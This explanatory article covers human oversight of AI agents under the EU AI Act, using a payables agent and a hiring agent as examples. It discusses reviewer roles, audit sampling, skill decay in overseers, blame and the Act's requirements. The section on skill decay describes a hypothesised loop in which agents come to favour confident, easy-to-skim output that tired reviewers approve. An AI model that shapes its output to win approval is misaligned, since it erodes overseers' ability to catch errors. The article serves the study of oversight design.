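Someone has to be responsible for each of these jobs. Companies often can't show who is, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. Teams assume that an organisational chart is enough, but it doesn't show who is on duty at three o'clock on Friday or whether that person may stop the agent.

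For accounts payable, the jobs could look like this.

| Job | Who could do it | What that person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of payables | What the agent is for, and whether it keeps running |
| Case reviewer | The supervisor, or a named colleague on duty | Approvals, questions and handoffs from the shared queue |
| Second reviewer | Someone in treasury | The largest payments, after the first reviewer |
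| Authority holder | Financial controller | Any increase in what the agent may do alone |
| Auditor | Internal audit | Whether finished work, including approved work, was right |

A small company will have to combine some of these jobs, but it should avoid letting the person who gains from faster payments also decide which payments need no approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly recommend that reviewers not benefit when an agent's output is approved. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on an empty queue has a reason to approve requests.

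A second reviewer helps only if they judge independently of the first. Suppose each of two people catches 60% of bad payments. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second person approves whatever the first approved, they still catch only 60%, at twice the cost. The interface can encourage independence by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has entered one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard against deferring to the agent, in which reviewers record their own view before they see its recommendation.

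A company should record every agent's owner, purpose, model, tools, data access and the people it affects, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. This inventory should include agents that teams installed without going through central purchasing, since nobody can supervise an agent they don't know about. The log entry for each action should also identify the versions of the model and the rules in force at the time. Otherwise an auditor who finds a bad payment from March can't tell whether the agent broke its limits or the limits were different then.

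### Who may give an agent more authority?

Reviewers shouldn't widen an agent's authority by themselves, because they answer its prompts and have the most to gain from fewer of them. The supervisor could propose raising the €10,000 limit, and the financial controller could approve the change for three months, with the reason on record. Anyone on duty should be able to lower the limit immediately.

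The controller also needs better evidence than a long list of approvals, because people may have stopped reading what they approve. Auditing a random sample of finished payments is better, but the sample has to be large. If an auditor checks 100 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which at 1,000 payments a week would be about 30 wrong ones. To rule out a rate above 0.5% with the same confidence, the auditor would need to check about 600 payments and find no errors.

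The choice of payments to audit also matters, because six hundred correct payments of €500 are weak evidence about payments of €15,000 or payments to a new supplier. A new model or tool can change how the agent behaves, so the controller should review the higher limit after either change.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

All of these jobs require people who can recognise a bad payment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually destroys this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's warning that operators of automated plants lose the skills they need in an emergency.

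Human oversight can weaken in three steps. First, people who delegate work get less practice in gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something looks wrong, and newcomers may never learn these skills. Second, a supervisor whose agent rarely needs help has little reason to stay engaged, so she knows less about the current situation when she has to step in. Third, the agent may change, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favor agents that produce such output, which gives the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

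The evidence is strongest for parts of the first two steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of professional skills, early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers who described supervising agents as "stultifying". They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers said they felt distant from the agent's code. Passi worked on both papers, so they aren't independent support.

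But writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work, and a person who feels distant from some code may still be able to understand it. A study could settle the matter by following the same reviewers for a year or more and testing whether they miss more errors over time. The third step is plausible but still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop.

The evidence that a loss of skill would matter is stronger. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent errors than beginners did. So even if agents erode skills slowly, a company that stops training new staff could lose much of its ability to find errors as experienced people retire.

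### Keeping people able to step in

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, from enforced breaks to questions that appear before an important approval, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Some of the most useful remedies work whether or not reviewers notice they are tired.

The simplest option is regular practice without the agent. The payables supervisor could match 20 invoices by hand each week, including some difficult ones. She needs free time to keep the queue short, and she can use it for this practice because she can put the invoices aside when a case arrives. Rotating people between supervising an agent and doing the work themselves has a similar effect.

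If the company plants fake bad payments to measure its catch rate, a miss could also lead to a break, a change of task or more training. But judging one person takes many planted errors. If the supervisor catches 10 out of 20, her real catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%. The company would do better to combine the whole team's results and use them to fix the screen or the workload.

Software could detect subtler signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who stops opening attachments when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a supervisor who knows the software times her can leave each prompt open for 40 seconds while reading email.

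There is little evidence that most of these remedies work for agents specifically. Users may also dislike them, since people in early studies tended to prefer systems that did less to prevent overreliance. A company should probably start with manual practice and planted errors, which are cheap and informative even if they don't improve anyone's skills.

### The case for giving routine checks to machines

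The opposing view is that companies should stop giving people tasks they do badly. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of the EU's oversight rule "while defeating its purpose".

Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this. They recommend automating any check that doesn't require judgement and setting limits that reserve people's attention for real decisions. They disagree with people who expect the problem to go away without intervention, and they answer three objections.

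The first argument is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught more silent errors after seeing their earlier results, so feedback may help people adjust.

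The second objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a reviewer needs skill to use an explanation and that no screen can make up for a shift that is too long. This reply is convincing because people using an improved trace missed as many errors as before and felt more confident.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the third, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated this and different users want conflicting things. Even a perfectly obedient payables agent would need someone to decide between purchasing and the supplier when they disagree.

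So machines should probably take over routine checks, but the comparison of catch rates doesn't account for how supervisors learn. People learn what a normal invoice looks like by checking easy cases. If software handles all of those, supervisors see only the strange ones, and the company has to provide the missing practice another way.

### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the supervisor approves a payment to a fraudster at 4:40 p.m., after 60 harmless prompts and with 14 cases waiting. The record shows her name, the time and the word "approved", so the company could easily conclude that she caused the loss.

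In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human in an automated system can end up taking the moral and legal blame for a failure, even with little control over it, and that this protects the technology instead of the person. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

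An approval prompt can easily create a crumple zone. The supervisor didn't choose the model, the wording of the prompt or the number of cases, but she may be blamed for a mistake because her click is the last step before the money leaves. Sometimes the reviewer is at fault, since even one with time, clear information and a light workload may be careless. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to record each decision and the conditions under which it was made, including what the prompt showed, how many cases were waiting, and whether the reviewer could have refused without missing a target.

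Before assigning anyone to approve payments, the company can also ask what that person could realistically do about a bad one. If they could do nothing, it should redesign the check or admit that no person controls that step.

### Which agents does the EU's AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include them. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. However, the Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems.

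Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring exams and deciding whether someone can get a loan.

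The payables agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't among these uses. An agent that answers questions about deliveries or edits ordinary business software probably isn't either. But if the company had the payables agent use its records to rank the clerks by performance, that use would probably fall under managing workers.

A company can't avoid the EU's rules for high-risk AI just by having a person make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than grounds for exempting them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* adds that a hiring system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even when a recruiter formally decides.

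General office agents are harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its maker presents as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the maker clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. If a company changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the company can take on the maker's legal duties.

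The guidelines won't bind anyone even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines.

### When do the rules apply?

The oversight rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

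Some duties apply sooner. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that this requirement also covers agents that aren't high-risk. The payables agent should therefore tell suppliers' staff that they are corresponding with an AI.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build them into the system or specify them for the company that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which contains the amended text, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The table applies them to an agent that screens job applicants.

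| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean in practice | Why it may be difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Notice that the agent rejects nearly everyone with a foreign degree | Each rejection looks reasonable by itself |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score may be wrong | People can know this and follow the score anyway |
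| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 does and doesn't measure | The agent's explanation may not match how it reached the score |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the agent rejected | The applicant may already have the rejection email |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the agent and see whom it has written to | Sub-agents may still be sending emails |

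The second requirement seems the weakest. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated aid could be wrong, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning on the screen might therefore satisfy a rule about awareness without preventing many errors. The stop requirement demands more than halting the process, because the agent must also be in "a safe state". An agent that stops after rejecting half the applicants, without recording which ones, is hardly in a safe state.

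Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone's face from a distance, and this requirement has exceptions. The article's text does not require a person to approve every action a hiring agent takes.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further and argues that oversight set up in advance can comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as long as people can inspect the system and interpret what it does. This suits agents better than a stream of prompts. But the Act also requires that people can oversee and interrupt a system while it is in use, so even good limits are unlikely to be enough if nobody is available to stop the agent. The paper leaves open who should be responsible for the advance work. The maker knows the model, while the company using it knows the applicants, and each may assume the other has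 dealt with a given risk.

### What the company using the agent has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of any company that uses a high-risk system. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and notify the maker and the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Before using such a system at work, the company must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them.

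The requirement that overseers have "authority" and "support" offers them some protection against being blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A recruiter who gets 300 rejections to confirm in an hour, and who needs a manager's permission to reverse one, has neither authority nor support in any useful sense. It is too early to know whether a court would agree, since the duty hasn't taken effect.

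The Act also doesn't define how many errors an overseer has to catch for oversight to be effective. Technical standards could give companies more certainty, because the law presumes that a system meets the requirements if it follows the official standards. But the European Parliament timeline shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until they publish a standard for oversight, an employer could test its own oversight with planted errors, such as wrongly rejected applicants.
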